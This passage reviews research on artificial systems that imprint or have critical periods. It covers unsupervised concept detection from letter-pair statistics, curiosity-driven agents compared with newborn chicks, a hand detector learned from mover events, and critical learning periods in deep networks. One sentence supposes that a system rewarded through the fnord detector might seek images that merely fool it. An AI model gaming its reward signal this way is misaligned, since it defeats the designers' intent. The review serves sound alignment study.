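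It is also uncertain whether the window for a social drive should ever close completely. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines a pessimist arguing that people stay decent partly because they have real contact with others who might catch them doing wrong. An optimist replies that designers might adjust an AI so that it doesn't need this contact. If the pessimist is right, a single window early in training would not be enough, and the drive would need occasional updates from real people for as long as the system was in use.

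## Artificial systems that imprint or have critical periods

*The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to find a particular concept, without labels or a proxy detector, in a system that learns for itself. It illustrates the problem with a beaver that people had raised indoors since infancy, which built a "dam" out of household items that its genes could hardly have described.

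### Finding a concept without labels

Pickett and his colleagues restated the problem in terms of letters. A neural network receives a long series of images, each representing one letter of English text from Wikipedia, and has to detect the nonsense sequence f-n-o-r-d. The designers have to write the detector before they know what the letters will look like.

One version uses images of handwritten letters, and the other uses photographs to stand for letters, with apples for "a" and beds for "f". The researchers also rearranged the pixels, so the network could not rely on built-in assumptions about how pictures are organised.

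Instead of labels, the network has a fixed table that lists how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, about 14 per cent of the letters that follow a "t" are "h". Training uses pairs of neighbouring images:

1. The network guesses which letter the first image shows.
2. The table turns this guess into a prediction of the next letter.
3. The network guesses the second letter from its image.
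4. Training adjusts the network so that the prediction and the second guess agree.

The network could make them agree by producing the same output for every image, so training also favours predictions that distinguish the right image from all the others.

This is like solving a cipher that replaces each letter with a symbol, but harder, because the network must also work out which images show the same letter. The table has to cover pairs of letters because some single letters, such as "l" and "h", are almost equally common.

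The researchers tested the detector on 20,000 new sequences, half of which were "fnord":

| Built-in knowledge | Accuracy with handwriting | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of letter pairs | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| Frequencies of single letters (better of two methods) | 69.1% | 56.1% |
| None (guessing) | 50% | 50% |

The method worked almost as well for 2,000 other target sequences, including some that never appeared in the training text. The network also identified 82 per cent of individual handwritten letters, about the same as an identical network trained with labels. It identified 24 per cent of photographs, compared with 33 per cent for the network trained with labels.

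Training usually got stuck on a wrong match between images and letters, so the researchers trained 64 networks from different random starting points and kept the one that best fitted the table. They also gave the detector the share of test sequences that would be "fnord", a second piece of built-in knowledge. The word almost never appears in ordinary text, so a detector that wrongly responded to 0.1 per cent of other sequences would raise 1,000 false alarms per million sequences. A stricter threshold would reduce these but might miss real examples.

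The experiment suggests a way around the difficulty that Byrnes and Cannell describe. The table gives each of the network's outputs a fixed role, so the designers know before training which output will come to represent "f" and could connect a drive to it in advance. Unlike a proxy detector, the table contains no information about what anything looks like.

However, the relations in the table have to hold in the world the system encounters, and in this study both the table and the test came from Wikipedia. Larger sets of concepts would also need a different method. Pickett and colleagues calculate that a table of pairs for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion entries, and they suggest using a language model instead.

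The network is far from having a drive. It takes no actions, and the researchers leave attaching a reward to the detector for future work. A system rewarded this way might look for anything that triggered the detector, including images that only fooled it. The test gave the network no opportunity to do this.

### Attachment from curiosity

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, built simulated agents that do act, and that imprint without a built-in preference for any object. Each agent moves around a virtual room and sees through a camera on its head. One network predicts how the agent's view will change after each action, and another chooses the actions. The second network learns from a reward:

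reward = prediction error − cost of moving

The cost of moving is small, so the agent mostly learns to seek out things it can't predict.

To test imprinting, the researchers raised each agent in a white chamber with one object that moved at random. They then switched off all learning and let the agent choose between that object and a version with a different colour or shape. The agents spent more time near the familiar object, whichever object they had grown up with.

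During training, the white walls were easy to predict and the moving object was not, so the curious agent learned to approach the object. When learning stopped, it kept this habit even though it no longer received any reward. It chose the familiar object over the new one, which might have been more surprising, because surprise could no longer change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues note that if learning had continued, the agents would have gone on seeking unpredictable experiences.

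Agents also learned to stay near each other. The researchers raised ten agents together in a virtual field with grass and trees, and another ten alone. In the test, agents raised together were on average 0.40 times as far from their nearest neighbour as expected from random positions, while those raised alone were 1.19 times as far. When the researchers reduced the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual strength, agents raised together did not form groups.

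Lee, Wood and Wood (2023) conclude in a later workshop paper, *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that these general learning mechanisms are enough for agents to learn core social behaviours quickly. This weakens one argument for a dedicated drive, because a preference for a familiar object in a choice test could come from curiosity and a limited period of learning. But the designers built in both the curiosity and the end of learning, which they imposed by steadily reducing the learning rate to zero during training.

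Real chicks also differ from these agents. They prefer novelty first and the familiar object later. Curiosity alone should produce the opposite change, because an object becomes less surprising as the chick learns about it. Chicks also imprint on stationary objects, which should quickly become predictable.

Chicks will learn a new task to see their imprinting object, which is the strongest evidence that they acquire more than a habit. The object must therefore still be rewarding. Lee's agents, by contrast, received no reward during the test and could not learn anything new. A closer model would keep the attachment fixed while the rest of the agent kept learning, as in Byrnes's sketch.

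### Chicks and machines in the same chamber

Animals and machines can differ because of what they have experienced as well as how they learn. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore gave chicks and artificial agents the same surroundings. They used results from chicks that Justin Wood had raised alone in chambers with screens on two walls, and built virtual copies of the chambers for curiosity-driven agents.

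For their first week, the chicks saw only one virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, Wood tested whether they preferred it to a blank screen and whether they could recognise it from other angles. The second test was difficult because the unfamiliar object had the same size and colour as their own and appeared from the angle at which they had seen their own. On most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore matched what they had seen before more closely, pixel by pixel, than their own object did from a new angle.

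Pak and his colleagues trained 312 machines with three kinds of curiosity reward, then stopped their learning before giving them the same tests:

| Result | Chicks | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object instead of a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

The machines' preference for the familiar object depended on their type of curiosity. Machines rewarded for failing to predict the result of their actions, as in the 2021 experiments, spent an average of 67 per cent of their time near the familiar object. Those rewarded according to how much a view differed from earlier ones averaged 50 per cent, which is no preference. In the recognition test, 21 per cent of all the machines preferred the unfamiliar object, apparently because its image more closely matched what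 they had seen.

The imprinting may have been weak because the object moved so regularly, unlike the randomly moving object in the 2021 experiment. A machine could learn to predict the regular movement and then respond less to the object. The experiment does not test this explanation, because all its machines saw the same regular movement.

*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* suggests that the chamber provides enough information to learn from, although poor vision might explain the failures of recognition. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) trained image networks on 10,000 simulated views of a single object. The best methods did about as well as the chicks, which had chosen correctly on 69 per cent of trials with new angles.

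Pak and his colleagues conclude that the problem probably lies in how their machines use visual information to act. This is plausible, but their machines had only two visual processing layers, while the image networks had 18. After training the image networks, the researchers also added a final layer and taught it to distinguish the two objects using labelled examples of both. A chick gets no labelled examples, and has to recognise its object without having seen the alternative and then approach it.

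*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) used features from image networks to predict which object the chicks would choose. Features learned without labels predicted the choices about as well as features learned with labels. But the networks had trained on both objects from every angle, so the result does not show that they could learn from a single chick's experience.

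Chicks may also have expectations that general learning would not produce. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that chicks raised in virtual worlds that responded to their movements expected hidden objects to continue to exist, even when their experience suggested otherwise. A machine that learned only from prediction errors would probably adopt whatever pattern its world followed.

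### From moving objects to hands and gaze

A simple built-in bias can direct learning towards something a general system would overlook. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) showed this with a computer model that learns to find hands in videos. At the time, general methods for finding objects did not discover hands by themselves, even with large amounts of training data.

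The model's teaching signal comes from "mover events", in which something moving makes a stationary thing move or change. To find them, the model divides the video into small squares and looks for a still square that movement enters and leaves within a second, after which the square is still again but looks different. A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence, but a ball rolling past does not, because the square looks the same afterwards.

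The researchers compared this signal with other ways to select parts of the video that might contain hands:

| What the model looks for | Selected patches that contained hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 65% |
| Any strong movement | 17% |
| Features typical of images of people | 2% |
| Eye-catching areas | 0.5% |
| Areas likely to contain an object | 0.2% |

The model then trained a hand detector on the patches that mover events had selected. The detector's most confident detections were correct 97 per cent of the time, even though about a third of its training examples were wrong, probably because the mistakes had less in common with each other than the hands did. But it found only 2 per cent of all hands, because it had mostly learned what hands look like when they grasp something.

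To find more hands, the model tracked each one it detected for up to two seconds and added the new views to its training examples. It also learned where hands tend to be in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. It could then use familiar arm positions to find hands that looked unfamiliar, and use hands it recognised to learn new arm positions. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a detector trained on hands that people had labelled.

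The model also learned gaze direction from mover events, since people usually look at what they reach for. When an event began, the model stored an image of the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. To judge the gaze of someone new, it found the ten most similar stored faces and averaged their directions. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers, although the researchers had excluded faces that both observers judged badly.

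Besides mover events, the model relied on a ready-made face detector and built-in methods for tracking and for relating hands to faces. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn this very early. Most of the videos showed actors moving their hands or handling objects in front of a fixed camera, which is much simpler than what a baby sees.

The researchers predict that if monkeys repeatedly see a mechanical device move objects, the brain areas that represent hands may come to represent the device too. This would be the same kind of mistake as a gosling imprinting on a boot. The model has no preference for hands, so it shows how a crude signal can teach a concept but not how that concept could become something an animal wants.

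### Critical periods that nobody programmed

The researchers ended learning in Lee's agents, but *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) found that early experience can have lasting effects on an artificial network even when it never stops learning.

Researchers trained a network to classify small photographs and blurred the images during the first part of training. They then trained it for 160 more passes through the clear images, the same number they gave a comparison network that never saw blurred ones. If the blur lasted beyond about the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error rate was much higher, at worst three times that of the comparison network. A shorter period of blur did the most damage when it came early in training, while the network was improving fastest, and had little or no effect when it came later.

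The critical period occurred even without a falling learning rate. In the original setup, the rate fell by 3 per cent with each pass, so after 100 passes it was below 5 per cent of its starting value. When the researchers kept the rate constant, they found a similar, though longer, critical period. Critical periods also appeared in several types of network, and were more pronounced in deeper ones.

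The kind of early experience mattered too. Turning the images upside down had no lasting effect, and replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Blurred images still contain useful information, but the network learns from them that fine detail is absent, while it learns nothing about real images from noise. Achille and colleagues compare the noise result with animals raised in darkness, whose critical period for vision can last longer than usual.

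To see what changed inside the network, they measured its Fisher information, which indicates how much a small change in a connection's strength affects the network's output. For a single connection:

change in output ∝ Fisher information × (change in strength)²

Total Fisher information rose sharply early in training and then fell, even as the network continued to improve. The network was most vulnerable to blur when Fisher information was high. Blur also made the network rely on its upper layers instead of its middle ones. The network could partly shift back to the middle layers if the researchers removed the blur early, but not if they removed it later. These results describe how the network became fixed, but the correlation with Fisher information does not establish the cause.

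Later work studied competition between two inputs, as happens when a child has one weak eye. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), researchers blurred the images entering one of a network's two pathways. The longer the blur lasted, the worse the network performed after they removed it, and again the effect was larger in deeper networks.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, explained this competition with networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Two pathways contribute to the same output. In the simplest case, where the connections in every layer of a pathway have the same strength, they grow according to:

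growth ∝ (current strength)^(number of layers − 1) × (amount left to learn)

Suppose researchers block one pathway for a while, leaving the other pathway's connections twice as strong. With two layers, the stronger pathway's connections grow twice as fast as the weaker one's, and with four layers they grow eight times as fast. Once the stronger pathway has fully learned a feature, nothing is left to learn, so the weaker one stops learning that feature even though it is no longer blocked.

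The researchers confirmed this in simulations. Blocking a pathway early left the other to learn everything, while blocking it late had almost no effect. Blocking it midway affected only the features the network had not yet learned. This resembles Vallentin's proposal that a young finch stops learning from its tutor one part of the song at a time.

In another simulation, researchers blocked one pathway early and permanently prevented the other from learning one feature. The blocked pathway later learned only that feature. A 1972 experiment on kittens had a similar result. When researchers covered one eye and damaged part of the retina in the other, the covered eye still came to supply the information that the damaged part no longer could.

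Kleinman and colleagues argue that critical periods depend mainly on a network's depth and the structure of its data, and so might not require chemical changes in the brain. Their model shows that early experience can have lasting effects without such changes, but the changes may still matter in animals, since a hormone injection can restore a chick's ability to imprint.

These critical periods also affect what a network can recognise, not what an agent approaches, and the same process would not preserve the attachment in Lee's agents. The weaker pathway stops learning because the stronger one has left it nothing to learn. But as a curious agent gets better at predicting its object, it gets less reward for staying nearby, so it would tend to lose the attachment if it kept learning.
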